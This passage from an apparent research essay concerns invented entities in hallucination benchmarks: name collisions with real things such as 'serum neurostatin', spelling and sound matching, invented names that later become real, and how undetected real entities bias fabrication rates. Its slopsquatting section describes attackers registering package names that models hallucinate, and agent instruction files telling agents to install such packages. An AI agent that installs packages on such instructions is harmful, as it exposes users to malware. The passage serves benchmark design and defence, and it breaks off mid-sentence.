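"Levamisole dermatitis", from the medical part of the collection, is a milder case. Levamisole is a real drug against parasitic worms, and dealers have often mixed it into cocaine, which has given some users severe skin damage. A model that explains the term as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has interpreted two ordinary medical words sensibly. Jung and Gonen's finer categories of abstention include answers that break a name into its parts and guess at a meaning. An answer that begins "this seems to combine" can therefore pass, while the same explanation fails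 if it is stated as fact. This distinction is partly justified because stating the explanation as fact implies that doctors use the term, but both answers contain the same information about levamisole.

The "Dock Hill miners' strike", another name in the collection, seems never to have happened. The phrase would still fit any strike by miners at a place called Dock Hill, whatever the newspapers called it. "Battle for Wagner", which Jung and Gonen use to show how their program joins phrases, comes closer to a real event. Union troops fought two battles for Fort Wagner in South Carolina in July 1863. Jung and Gonen don't say whether this name passed their corpus search.

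Vague names are the most likely to fit something real, so a name with conflicting parts is safer. "Polish Amarante municipal election" probably fits nothing, because Amarante is a town in Portugal, but a model may still answer with facts about the Portuguese town.

### The case of serum neurostatin

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis*, tested whether six models would go along with invented medical details. They created 300 short patient descriptions, each with one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. They counted a hallucination if a model elaborated on the fabricated detail. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82% across the models. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives two of the invented details, a "cardiac spiral sign" and a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin".

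Neurostatin is real. Romero-Ramírez, García-Álvarez and colleagues (2012), in *Specific Synthesis of Neurostatin and Gangliosides O-Acetylated in the Outer Sialic Acids*, describe it as GD1b with an acetyl group added at a particular position. GD1b is a ganglioside, one of a family of fatty molecules with sugars attached that are common in nerve cell membranes. Neurostatin strongly inhibits the growth of certain brain tumour cells, and the researchers used a bacterial enzyme to make it in quantity so that others could study it as a treatment for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. According to Desai and Bhushan (2017), in *Natural Bioactive Compounds*, it occurs naturally in small amounts in the mammalian brain, and researchers have purified it from the brains of rats, cattle and pigs.

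In their abstract, Omar and colleagues call the patient descriptions "physician-validated" but don't mention searching for existing uses of the terms. A physician could easily approve "serum neurostatin", since doctors don't order such a test and few would have read about the molecule. A search for "neurostatin" alone should have found the 2012 paper, which has the word in its title. In the press release *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, Mount Sinai, the team's institution, calls the terms made up.

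The clinical blood test for neurostatin does not appear to exist. The nearest real one is probably Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Ganglioside Antibodies Evaluation, Serum*, which helps diagnose nerve diseases caused by the immune system. It looks for antibodies against GD1b and two other gangliosides, and does not measure neurostatin. Researchers have looked in blood for a different acetylated ganglioside, a form of GD2. *Chimeric Antibody c.8B6 to O-Acetyl-GD2 Mediates the Same Efficient Anti-Neuroblastoma Effects* reports that they found ordinary GD2 but not the acetylated form in the serum of mice with tumours. Measuring gangliosides in blood is therefore a reasonable idea.

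A model that describes the molecule has arguably still fabricated, because the question concerns a patient's test result. No study establishes a normal range for serum neurostatin or links a high value to a disease, so a model that supplies either has invented it. A model with the information that neurostatin is scarce even in the brain has an extra reason to doubt that a hospital would measure it in blood, so familiarity with the molecule is no excuse.

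The statement "neurostatin is a form of the ganglioside GD1b that inhibits some tumour cells" is true and has published support. But it also elaborates on the supposedly fabricated detail, so a grader who believes the whole term is fictional would probably mark it down. In Mount Sinai's press release, Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, says that a made-up term could trigger a response "based entirely on fiction", but a response to this term need not be.

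The fair solution is to score claims about the test separately from claims about the molecule. A model that describes the molecule and says it knows of no such blood test should pass, and one that gives a reference range for the test should fail. An answer in between, such as "a raised level might reflect a reaction in the brain's supporting cells", is speculation from real facts, and should probably fail if the model uses it to support a diagnosis. Many of the answers that Omar and colleagues counted against the models would probably still fail, because the patient descriptions invite a clinical interpretation.

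This single item cannot explain the study's result. Suppose a model was scored as hallucinating on 150 of the 300 details, and one of those was a correct answer about neurostatin. Correcting the score would lower its rate from 50% to 49.7%. The rate would fall to 40% only if 30 of the details scored as hallucinations were real and the model was right about all of them. Omar and colleagues also found that a cautionary prompt reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%, and a single faulty item can hardly affect that comparison.

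Such mistakes affect the results of smaller tests more. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) used a similar rule for 45 questions that name nonexistent entities in orthodontics, so each question accounts for 2.2 percentage points. Mount Sinai says the team hopes hospitals and regulators will use its "fake-term" method to test systems before clinical use. If a hospital's list had 20 terms, one term like neurostatin would account for 5 percentage points.

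### Comparing spellings

The easiest near matches to find differ only in how they are typed. Before comparing two names, a program can convert both to lower case and remove accents, punctuation and spaces, so that "Story-House" and "Storyhouse" become identical. Removing accents can also make different words identical, as when Spanish *peña* ("rock") becomes *pena* ("sorrow"). German speakers may write *Müller* as either "Muller" or "Mueller", so it is safer to check both.

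British company law has rules for deciding when two names count as the same. Companies House, the registrar, refuses a name that is the "same as" one already in its index. Under regulations from 2015, it ignores differences in capitals, accents, punctuation, spaces, an opening "the", legal endings such as "Limited", and final words such as "UK" or "company". It also treats "&" as "and", and "1" as "one". "The Story-House UK Limited" is therefore the same as "Storyhouse Ltd".

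Under these rules, two names are the same only if they are identical once the differences the rules ignore are removed. "Storyhouze Limited" would pass, although the government can order a company to change a name that is "too like" an existing one. Before 2015 the rules also ignored "group", "holdings" and "services". A tester who invents firms would benefit from ignoring those words too, because a model is unlikely to distinguish "Verathen Group" from "Verathen Holdings".

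To catch misspellings, a program can calculate the *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one name into the other. Norminsk is two edits from Norilsk:

1. Delete the "m", which gives "Norinsk".
2. Replace the second "n" with "l", which gives "Norilsk".

For longer names the program builds up the answer from shorter pieces. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i letters of one name and the first j letters of the other, then

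$$D(i,j) = \min\{\,D(i-1,j)+1,\; D(i,j-1)+1,\; D(i-1,j-1)+c\,\}$$

where c is 0 if the i-th letter of the first name equals the j-th letter of the second, and 1 if it doesn't. The three options correspond to a deletion, an insertion, and a match or replacement. The starting values are D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, because turning a name into nothing takes one deletion per letter.

Two edits change a short name much more than a long one, so testers often convert the distance d into a similarity, 1 − d/L, where L is the length of the longer name. For Norminsk and Norilsk, the similarity is 1 − 2/8, or 75%.

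Norminsk comes from the dataset of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, who dropped an invented city if Google returned a real one that differed by one or two letters. Presumably Google did not return Norilsk, or they counted only replaced letters. They could have avoided relying on Google by comparing the name directly with every entry in GeoNames. A program can generate all the spellings one edit away and look those up, instead of calculating millions of distances for each name. An eleven-letter word like "neurostatin" has 587 such spellings.

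### Comparing sounds

Names can sound alike even if their spellings differ a good deal. Soundex, a code from the early twentieth century, keeps the first letter of a name, drops the vowels, and turns up to three of the remaining consonants into digits. Consonants with similar sounds get the same digit. The code and the edit distance make different mistakes:

| Pair | Edit distance | Similarity | Soundex codes |
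|---|---|---|---|
| neurostatin, neuronostatin | 2 | 85% | N623, N652 |
| Norminsk, Norilsk | 2 | 75% | N655, N642 |
| Losec, Lasix | 3 | 40% | L220, L220 |
| Vance, Vines | 3 | 40% | V520, V520 |

Losec and Lasix are real medicines, for stomach acid and fluid retention. Pharmacists and doctors in the United States confused them so often that the maker of Losec renamed it Prilosec in 1990. The edit distance between the names suggests little risk, but their Soundex codes are identical. But Soundex also gives the same code to Vance and Vines, which few people would confuse, and different codes to neurostatin and neuronostatin. Catherine and Katherine get different codes too, because Soundex always keeps the first letter. Newer codes such as Metaphone fix the first-letter problem.

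The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines spelling and sound in a program called POCA, short for Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis. It compares a proposed drug name with existing ones and gives each pair a combined score. The FDA's 2020 guidance divides the scores as follows:

| Combined score | FDA's description |
|---|---|
| 70% or more | Highly similar |
| 55% to 69% | Moderately similar |
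| 54% or less | Low similarity |

A high similarity score doesn't automatically rule out a name. Reviewers also consider whether the two names start with different letters or differ in length or number of syllables. For moderately similar pairs, they check whether the drugs' strengths or doses overlap, because if they don't, a pharmacist who misreads the name might notice that the dose is wrong.

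A tester who invents medicine names could adopt these limits, dropping names that score 70% or more and having a person review pairs that score between 55% and 69%. The limits are only a starting point, because the FDA wants to prevent people from misreading handwriting or mishearing a telephone order. A language model receives typed text in pieces of words, so it may not confuse the same pairs. Testers could find a suitable limit for a model by misspelling real names by different amounts and recording when it stops answering about the original.

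### Components, descriptions and other languages

Neither kind of comparison would have helped much with the full phrase "serum neurostatin", since "serum" alone adds five letters and a space. The tester has to look up each unusual word on its own. Descriptions need a different approach. For "Ava Tropical depression", the tester can quickly search lists of past storms for the name Ava. For the strike, the tester can look for places called Dock Hill, check whether any had a mine, and search for labour disputes there.

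A made-up word may also be an ordinary word in another language. An invented drug called "Kalmar" would share its name with a Swedish city, and *Kalmar* is German for squid. Dies and colleagues excluded any word that occurs in a natural language from their set of fictional statements, because the models they tested are multilingual. The rule makes sense for their material because some of their statements define a word, as in "Snozzberry is a type of berry", and a real meaning in Finnish or Swahili could make such a statement true or false. It is stricter than necessary for invented shops and medicines. A model asked in English about the side effects of Kalmar is unlikely to take the word to mean squid, and nearly every short, pronounceable word has a meaning in some language. Wiktionary, a free dictionary that covers thousands of languages, is a convenient place to check.

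Translated names are harder to catch because the two versions may have no letters in common. An invented Brazilian newspaper called the "Bahia Post" nearly matches the *Correio da Bahia*, a real newspaper from Salvador, because *correio* means "post". A model that knows the Brazilian press could reasonably take the English name for a translation. The tester should also translate the meaningful parts of a name into the language of the entity's supposed location and check the result.

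### What to do with a near match

The simplest remedy is to discard the item. This is nearly always right for a collection the size of *PHANTOMBENCH*, which a program can extend with almost no effort. But Omar and colleagues' patient descriptions took physicians' time, so a tester would want to keep the rest of the description and change only the name.

Any changed name has to go through all the checks again. Inserting two letters to repair "neurostatin" could produce "neuronostatin", which would be worse. *The Physiology of Neuronostatin* describes it as a small hormone, first reported in 2008, that reduces food intake in animals and affects blood sugar regulation. A blood test for a hormone is plausible, and a model would have plenty of real physiology to draw on.

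Adding a qualifier often keeps an invented event or person from matching a real one. No storm fits "the Ava tropical depression of 1996 in the Gulf of Mexico", and a professor with a common name is much easier to rule out once the question names an employer. Qualifiers also make vague names more specific, which the invented events in *PHANTOMBENCH* need. The qualifier must still exclude the real namesake. In "serum neurostatin", the word "serum" rules out a real blood test, but a model can still say true things about the molecule.

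If a model ignores the date and describes the 2018 cyclone, the tester should record this separately from cases where a model makes up a storm, because the model has mistaken a real cyclone for the one in the question. A model that points out the mismatch and mentions the real cyclone should get credit for abstaining.

The last option is to keep the name and accept correct answers about the namesake. The judge then needs a note for that item, similar to the memos in *Refusing the Impossible* that state which package is missing from which registry. For neurostatin, the note might read: "The molecule is real. Count only invented claims about a blood test." This loses some of the convenience of invented entities, because someone has to research the namesake and check what the model says about it. The extra work is worthwhile for a few items that took a lot of work to make, and for a finished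 test whose questions are fixed. If the testers have saved the models' answers, they can rescore them with the note and see whether the result changes.

### Whether strict filtering leaves only odd names

Removing every invented name that nearly matches a real one could make a test too easy, because a model might immediately dismiss the odd names that remain.

Jung and Gonen's detailed results give this objection some support. One of their medical sets includes combinations of real disease words, such as "hemophilia lymphoma". Another includes new single words, such as "Clutterine" and "Convulorrhea". When asked what the names meant, the six main models fabricated an answer for an average of 47.0% of the first set and 22.1% of the second, and all six had a higher rate on the first. A tester who excluded every real component would be using names more like those in the second set, and might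 report less than half as much fabrication.

But the higher rate is not necessarily more accurate. "Hemophilia lymphoma" could mean a lymphoma in somebody with haemophilia, and a model that explains it this way has not necessarily invented a disease. "Clutterine" offers much less to interpret. Some of the gap may therefore come from reasonable readings that the judge marked as fabrications. The sets also differ in size and subject matter.

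Misspelling a real name may even make a test easier. The models in *Refusing the Impossible* accepted misspelled package names far less often than wholly invented ones, perhaps because they recognised the original name and noticed the mistake. Removing misspellings could therefore raise the measured acceptance rate, not lower it as the objection implies.

The filter should therefore be strictest where a correct answer about something real could count as fabrication. An invented entity should be removed or qualified if it has the same name as a real thing of the same kind, or if a real thing fits its description. Real components can stay if the judge's instructions allow for true statements about them. Names that only distantly resemble real ones in spelling can stay too. Real names also have close neighbours, such as Losec and Lasix, so a test set with none would be unusual. If 30% of real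 medicines have a name within two edits of another medicine's, a tester could aim for roughly the same share among the invented ones and report the fabrication rate for those near matches separately.

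## Entities that become real after the test is built

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel open their paper with a question that mentions two language models named after animals, the real Platypus and an invented "Wolf", which they note "did not exist when this paper was authored". The paper appeared in February 2024. In March, other researchers presented WoLF, which uses a language model to interpret chest X-rays. In July, researchers at Nvidia and several universities presented Wolf, which writes captions for videos.

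Neither is exactly the Wolf in the question, which would be a text model like Platypus. But a chatbot trained in 2025 could describe either one accurately, and a benchmark that still listed Wolf as hypothetical would score the description as a hallucination. Correcting the list would change nearly every score, because the judge that Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel use applies different rules to real and hypothetical terms:

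| What the model answers | Label while the term is hypothetical | Label once the term is real |
|---|---|---|
| Describes it correctly | Hallucination | Valid |
| Describes it wrongly | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Does not know it | Valid | Irrelevant |
| Denies that it exists | Valid | Hallucination |

The correction is also harder than it looks because the judge checks descriptions against a copy of Wikipedia from 1 April 2023, which cannot cover a system from 2024.

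An invented name can go out of date in two ways. Something real may take the name, as happened with Wolf, or people may start writing about the invented thing as if it were real. Either can put text about the name into a model's training data, but a description of the named thing can be true only in the first case.

### New things that take the name by chance

A check is good only for the day the tester runs it. People keep founding companies, drafting bills and naming products, and some choose a name the tester invented. Britain's company register gained about 890,000 companies in the year to March 2024. If each had a one in 100 million chance of taking a particular name, the chance that at least one took it that year would be about 0.9%. The chance should be far smaller for an invented word like "Verathen" and may well be larger for a pleasant compound like "Storyhouse".

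Members of the US Congress introduced more than 15,000 bills in 2023 and 2024. An invented "Clean Rivers Act" has the kind of title a legislator would choose, so it is probably more likely to become real than most invented company names. Invented species are much less likely to become real, although taxonomists describe thousands of new species every year. *Penapis lusitanica* would become real only if someone found a new bee in that Chilean genus and named it after Portugal.

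Some invented names are given to real entities on a schedule. The World Meteorological Organization publishes its lists of Atlantic storm names in advance and reuses each list after six years. If an invented storm has a name near the top of next year's list, a real storm will probably have that name within months.

Dasu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hallucination in their programming test. *Absolute* hallucinations are false claims about requests that can never be met, such as one for a compression program that shrinks every possible file without losing information. *Relative* hallucinations are false now but could become true, and they include claims about packages, compiler options and software versions that nobody has released.

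A tester can often keep a question's false premise from becoming true later by adding a past date. No new cyclone can strike Madagascar in 1996, and nobody can now release a language model in 2022. A model may still ignore the date and describe a newer entity with the same name, and the date does not help if the supposedly invented entity already existed.

### Packages registered because models invented them

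A nonexistent software package can become real because models recommend it. Models tend to recommend the same nonexistent packages repeatedly, so an attacker can register a package under one of those names and wait for programmers to install it. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*.

Willison (2024) summarises an early demonstration in which the security researcher Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models and noted which invented packages came up more than once. One was "huggingface-cli", a wrong name for a real tool from the AI company Hugging Face. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name in January 2024, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of these downloads probably came from the many programs that copy new packages automatically.

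More recently, AI agents have been following the instructions themselves. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes registering "react-codeshift" on npm on 14 January 2026. A language model had made up the name, and 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for agents to install it. People had copied the instructions from one another, and even translated them into Japanese, without checking that the package existed. Eriksen's package was empty, but downloads began anyway.

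A tester who checked npm for "react-codeshift" on 13 January would have found nothing, and the note "not published on npm" would have stayed true for one more day. The name was already a poor choice for a test, though, because 237 repositories contained it. The tester would have learned this by searching the web or GitHub.

How often this happens is less clear. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that even the model with the lowest package hallucination rate named 605 different nonexistent packages across 39,969 prompts. It also found that people had registered some of the hallucinated names, at least one of them with malware.

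*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that a detection program flagged 179 package recommendations from language models as hallucinated, and half of them turned out to be on PyPI. The study does not show whether the hallucination or the registration came first, so we can't conclude that half of all invented packages later become real. Some of the registered names are also old or legitimate. "Taskgraph" is the name of a Mozilla project. "Pil", which accounts for 36 of the 179 flags, is the old image library that Pillow replaced. Models that recommend it are probably repeating outdated tutorials.

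Publishing a test of invented packages may increase the risk. Ten of the twelve invented npm packages that Dasu and colleagues used fooled at least 16 of their 17 models, and the prompts are public, so an attacker could use them to find names that models readily accept. The testers could register the names themselves, as Eriksen did, which would protect programmers but also make the packages real. The judge's memo should then state that the package exists but is empty, and that any function a model describes is therefore still invented.

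### A guitar feature and a fishing lodge

Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into music that users can play back. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) describes how the site's error logs began to fill with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters. People had been getting instructions from ChatGPT to import such text into Soundslice to hear it, but the site had never supported this. The company considered posting disclaimers, then decided to build the importer.

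A test question from early 2025 about how to import ASCII tablature into Soundslice would have had a false premise. After the company added the importer, the same question had a correct answer. ChatGPT's earlier instructions were still made up, since the model could not have known about a feature that nobody planned to build soon. Questions about missing features of real products need especially frequent checks, because a company can add a feature in days and may have reason to if many people ask for it.

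A mapmaker had the same problem long before language models. In the 1920s, Otto G. Lindberg and Ernest Alpers of the General Drafting Company scrambled their initials to make "Agloe" and put a hamlet of that name on a map of New York State. They invented it to catch rival mapmakers, since anyone else whose map showed Agloe had presumably copied theirs. When Agloe appeared on a Rand McNally map, Rand McNally replied that there was a real business of that name at the spot.

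According to WRVO's *An Imaginary Town Becomes Real, Then Not. True Story* (2014), the business was a general store whose owners took the name from the map. The evidence for a fishing lodge is better. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *In search of Agloe*, a reprint of a New York Times report, says buyers of a local fishing spot named their venture Agloe Lodge Farms in 1930, five years after the map appeared. It also quotes a 1944 newspaper as saying that an official of a map firm was among the first guests and suggested putting the place on the map. Longtime residents say there was never a general store.

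The business, whichever it was, did not make the hamlet real. A model's description of Agloe as a fishing lodge in the Catskills would be true, but any population it gave for Agloe in 1935 would be made up. Agloe appeared on Google Maps in 2013, after the business had closed, and Google removed it on 17 March 2014, within hours of a question from The New York Times. A tester would therefore have found the town on Google Maps in February 2014 but not in April. The removal changed little for a model working from memory, because decades of maps and articles about Agloe remained.

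### Records of things that still do not exist

Bixonimania, the invented eye disease, shows how a name can enter the published record even though the thing it names does not exist. In November 2024, eight months after the first blog post, the name appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark skin around the eyes. They described bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited one of the fake preprints.

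The context made the claim look better supported than it was. The sentence about bixonimania follows a discussion of screen time, and the article's patients with severe darkening reported an average of 6.6 hours of screen time a day, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild darkening. A reader, or a model trained on the article, would find an invented disease next to real measurements that seem to fit it. The measurements concern dark skin around the eyes in general and provide no evidence of a separate disease.

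The journal's editor-in-chief retracted the article on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives three irrelevant references as the reason, including one to "a fictitious disease", and says the article's three authors disagree with the decision. For 16 months, anyone who searched the medical literature for the name could find an apparently sound article that treated the disease as real. If a model's training text ends in that period, it may include the article but not the retraction.

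Newer models may have learned that bixonimania is a hoax. The hoax became widely known in 2026, and Smithsonian magazine notes that bixonimania has its own Wikipedia page. A well-informed model should now say that researchers made the disease up to test chatbots. The name was unknown at first, then falsely documented as a real disease, and is now well known as a fake. It is therefore no longer a good test of whether a model will say it doesn't know a term, although it could still test whether a model has learned about the hoax.

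Once testers publish a list of invented names, later models may be trained on it, along with the statement that the names are invented. A model that then declines to describe those names may do so because the list was in its training text. The names still refer to nothing, but a higher score need not mean that the model has become more likely to decline to describe other unfamiliar names.

The bixonimania preprints existed as documents, although their lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, was invented. Other papers exist only as references, like the "phantom entries" that Fiorillo warns about. Such an entry gains a citation each time another author copies the reference, even though nobody wrote the paper.

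Even a long citation record therefore shows only that people have mentioned the title. A tester who invented the title should still replace it, for the same reason as with bixonimania.

### The rate of decay

Suppose that each year a fraction h of the entities that are still unreal becomes real. A share 1 − h survives the first year, (1 − h)² survives the second, and so on. After t years, the share that has become real is

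$$S(t) = 1 - (1-h)^t$$

With h at 1%, the share after three years is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. In a set of 784 terms, the size of Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel's final list, that would be about 23 terms. Other rates give:

| Share becoming real each year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 14.3% | 22.6% |
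| 20% | 20% | 48.8% | 67.2% |

These figures assume that no entity was real at the start. If the first checks missed some real entities, and these made up a share c of the set, the share that is real after t years is 1 − (1 − c)(1 − h)^t. For example, if 2.6% of the entities were real at the start and 1% of the remaining invented ones become real each year, about 5.5% of the set is real after three years.

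The value of h depends mainly on how easily somebody can create the thing, how many people are creating things of that kind, and whether the name appeals to them:

| Kind of invented entity | Likely h | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An event with a past date | Zero | The past cannot change |
| A species with a swapped name | Close to zero | A new species would need this exact pair of words |
| A company with a made-up name | Low | Few founders would think of the same word |
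| A company or law named with common words | Moderate | Founders and legislators favour such names |
| A package that models often recommend | Possibly high | Registration is free, and attackers want the name |
| The next unused bill number | Close to 100% | The legislature numbers its bills in order |

Using one average rate for a mixed set overestimates how many names will become real over several years, because the riskiest names become real first and the rest are safer. Suppose a tenth of the names have an h of 10% and the others never become real. The average in the first year is 1%. With h at 1%, the formula predicts that 9.6% of the set will be real after ten years, but the correct figure is 6.5%. Calculating each kind separately and adding up the results avoids this error.

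Testers can estimate h, the share of invented names that become real each year, by repeating their original checks. If 12 of 800 names have become real after 18 months, 98.5% have not, and h is 1 − 0.985^(1/1.5), or about 1%. The 12 should include only things that came into being after the first check. Some new hits will be older things that a search engine has just indexed or pages about the test itself, and counting them would make h too high.

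### Scoring by date and search access

When an invented entity becomes real, the tester does not have to discard it for every model. What matters is when public text about the real thing first appeared and whether the model could reach that text:

| First public text about the entity | Model without search | Model with search |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model's training cutoff | Remove the item | Remove the item |
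| After the cutoff but before the model answered | Keep the item | Remove the item |
| After the model answered | Keep the score | Keep the score |

The date of the first text about an entity is safer to use than the date the entity began, because companies announce products months before selling them and newspapers discuss bills before anybody introduces them. Training cutoffs are also approximate. Training data often contains little text from the last few months before the cutoff, and developers may add newer text in later training. A tester could reasonably remove any item if the first text about it appeared within six months of the cutoff.

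The middle row is the least obvious. Imagine a model whose training text ends in June 2023 and that cannot search the web. Somebody asks it about the Wolf language model in 2025, after two systems with that name have appeared. It could answer in several ways:

- It says that Wolf has 13 billion parameters and specialises in legal documents. The model has made this up, exactly as it would have in 2023. The later systems gave it no grounds for the claim.
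- It says that it has no information about a model called Wolf. This was true in 2023 and is still true.
- It says that no language model called Wolf exists. This was a fair statement in 2023, but by 2025 it is at best misleading and, if the question covers the X-ray system, false.

The first answer counts as a fabrication and the other two as abstentions. The denial is wrong, but the model has not supplied details about something it doesn't know. Under the definition from Bang and colleagues, the denial is a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination, because it is consistent with the training text. Under the rules of Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, it would count as a hallucination as soon as somebody moved Wolf to the list of real terms. That seems too strict, since the model had no way to learn of the change.

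A plain statement of ignorance is better than a denial because it stays true if the entity later becomes real. Testers should record the two separately, because frequent denials that new things exist may mislead users even if the model's fabrication rate is low. A response avoids this problem if it states only that the model had no record of the thing when its training ended.

An invented description may also come true by luck, as ChatGPT's claim about Soundslice did. The tester should still count an answer from before it came true as a fabrication. The same answer from a model trained after July 2025 may be correct, since its training data could include information about the importer.

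For a model with search, the date of the answer matters more than the training cutoff. If the model answers in the morning and somebody registers the package that afternoon, the answer keeps its score. Search results also lag behind events, so a model may search properly and still find nothing about a shop that opened last week. Removing the item is simpler than deciding what the model should have found.

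### Keeping a test set usable

Each item should have a history that records every check, the date the tester made up the name, and the exact kind of thing that is supposed not to exist. If the entity later becomes real, the tester should add the date of the first text about it.

Testers should repeat the checks immediately before each use of the test. For models without search, they should look for entities that appeared before the newest model's cutoff. Jung and Gonen's search of text ending in 2023, for example, cannot show whether a name appears in the 2025 text that a newer model was trained on. For models with search, testers should check on the day of the test, and again afterwards if the test runs for weeks. Checking package names takes minutes, so there is little reason to skip it. Web searches take longer, and a tester with limited time should start with the kinds of entity that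 have the highest h.

A name retired from the test because it became real should stay retired, even if the entity later disappears. A package may be removed from its registry after somebody finds malware in it, and a tester who saw only that the name was free again might return it to the test. But *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reports that models still suggest names that once hosted malware. The names of closed shops and of hoaxes whose pages are gone should also stay retired, because text about them may survive in training data.

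A retired item needs a replacement of the same kind. If the tester replaces every invented package that becomes real with an invented species, the test will gradually measure something else. New items also make comparisons with earlier results harder, so it helps to report scores for both the full current set and the items in use from the beginning.

How to treat old results depends on when the real entity appeared. If it already existed when the tester built the test, the tester missed it in the first check and should correct every affected score. If it appeared later, scores from before that date are still right. The tester only has to recalculate them when comparing an old model with a new one, so that both scores cover the same items.

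Suppose an old model fabricated answers to 150 of 500 probes, a rate of 30%. Fifteen of the entities have since become real, and the old model had fabricated answers about three of them. On the remaining 485 probes, it fabricated 147 answers, or 30.3%. Testers should compare the new model's result on the same 485 probes with this rate, though 30% remains the correct result for the original test. They can calculate the new rate only if they saved the score for each probe. It is better to save the full answers too, since testers may later need to separate denials from statements of ignorance.

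## How undetected real entities distort the measured fabrication rate

A few real entities may remain in a test set even after careful checks. How much they distort the measured fabrication rate depends on how many there are and how often the model gives details about them.

Let c be the residual collision share, F the true fabrication rate (the share of truly invented entities about which the model gives details), and K the share of the undetected real entities about which it gives details. The judge scores every entity as invented, so it counts details about either kind as fabrication. In a test with N probes, it marks down (1 − c)NF answers about invented entities and cNK answers about real ones. Dividing the total by N gives the measured rate:

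$$M = (1-c)F + cK$$

Subtracting F from both sides gives the error:

$$M - F = c(K - F)$$

K and F both lie between 0 and 100%, so the error can never be larger than c. If 2.6% of the entities are real, the share left over in the earlier example of a search with 90% sensitivity, the measured rate is at most 2.6 percentage points off. That matters little for a model that fabricates often, but a lot for one that rarely does. With K at 80%, the formula gives:

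| True fabrication rate | Measured rate | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.0% | +2.0 |
| 10% | 11.8% | +1.8 |
| 40% | 41.0% | +1.0 |
| 80% | 80.0% | 0 |
| 95% | 94.6% | −0.4 |

The real entities double the measured rate when the true rate is 2%, but few readers would notice the difference when it is 40%. The error is negative when K is below F, that is, when the model gives details about real entities less often than about invented ones.

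### Right and wrong answers about real entities

K includes both correct descriptions that the judge wrongly marks as fabrications and details that the model did make up about real entities.

Results on questions about real things show how much the mixture varies. The table uses the short Wikipedia questions from Bang and colleagues' benchmark. Bang and colleagues reported the figures for the three older models. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), who used a different judge, reported those for Apertus 1.5 8B in *Apertus 1.5*. This open model comes from a Swiss project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS.

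| Model | Questions attempted | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.9% | 52.6% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43.2% | 31.6% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.4% | 17.7% | 18.7% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 86.7% | 15.2% | 71.5% |

GPT-4o and Apertus both attempt most questions, but GPT-4o is right more than half the time and Apertus is usually wrong. If 2.6% of the test entities were real but undetected, and each model handled them as it handles these questions, the judge would penalize correct answers on 1.4% of all probes for GPT-4o and 0.4% for Apertus.

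The share of questions a model attempts is a rough proxy for K. It could be too high because the questions come from good-quality Wikipedia articles, whose subjects are better documented than a shop that a web search missed. But the questions also ask for one precise fact, and the share could be too low if a model declines to give a date but would still describe the subject in general terms.

The error could be negative for Claude 3 Haiku. It gave details about 69.1% of the swapped species and medicine names in *HalluLens*, but attempted only 36.4% of the questions about real things. If K were 36.4% and 2.6% of the swapped names were real, its true fabrication rate would be about 70.0%, slightly higher than the published figure.

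K can also change between versions of the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer from memory, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. If a test contains undetected real entities, the measured fabrication rate could therefore rise between two such versions even if they treated invented entities identically.

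### How a better model can rank lower

Suppose model A has a true fabrication rate of 2% and gives details about 80% of real entities, while model B has a true rate of 3% and gives details about only 20%. If 2.6% of the supposedly invented entities in the test are real, A's measured rate is 4.0% and B's is 3.4%. B looks more reliable even though its true fabrication rate is 1.5 times A's.

In general, A has the lower true rate but the worse score when

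$$K_A - K_B > \frac{1-c}{c}\,(F_B - F_A)$$

With c at 2.6%, the fraction is about 37, so a true lead of one percentage point is overturned only if the better model gives details about real entities at least 37 points more often than the other model. Real models can differ by more than that. GPT-4o attempted 95.9% of the Wikipedia questions, while Llama 3.1 8B attempted only 16.9%.

Two of the published scores could be in the wrong order. On the *HalluLens* names that language models invented, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.58% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 7.32%, so the smaller model looks slightly better. But the larger model attempted 48.0% of the Wikipedia questions, nearly three times the smaller model's share. If we use these shares for K, the order reverses when more than about 2.4% of the names are real. Nobody knows whether that many are, and with 1,950 names a gap of 0.74 points could easily be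 chance anyway, so the two models are best treated as tied.

A model that refuses every question would score 0%, which is better than the 2.6% scored by a perfect model, one that describes every real entity correctly and never describes an invented one.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Solving the formula for F gives the corrected rate:

$$F = \frac{M - cK}{1-c}$$

The lowest score on those 1,950 names belongs to Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024. It gave details about 2.28% of them, or roughly 44 names. How many of those were mistakes depends heavily on c and K:

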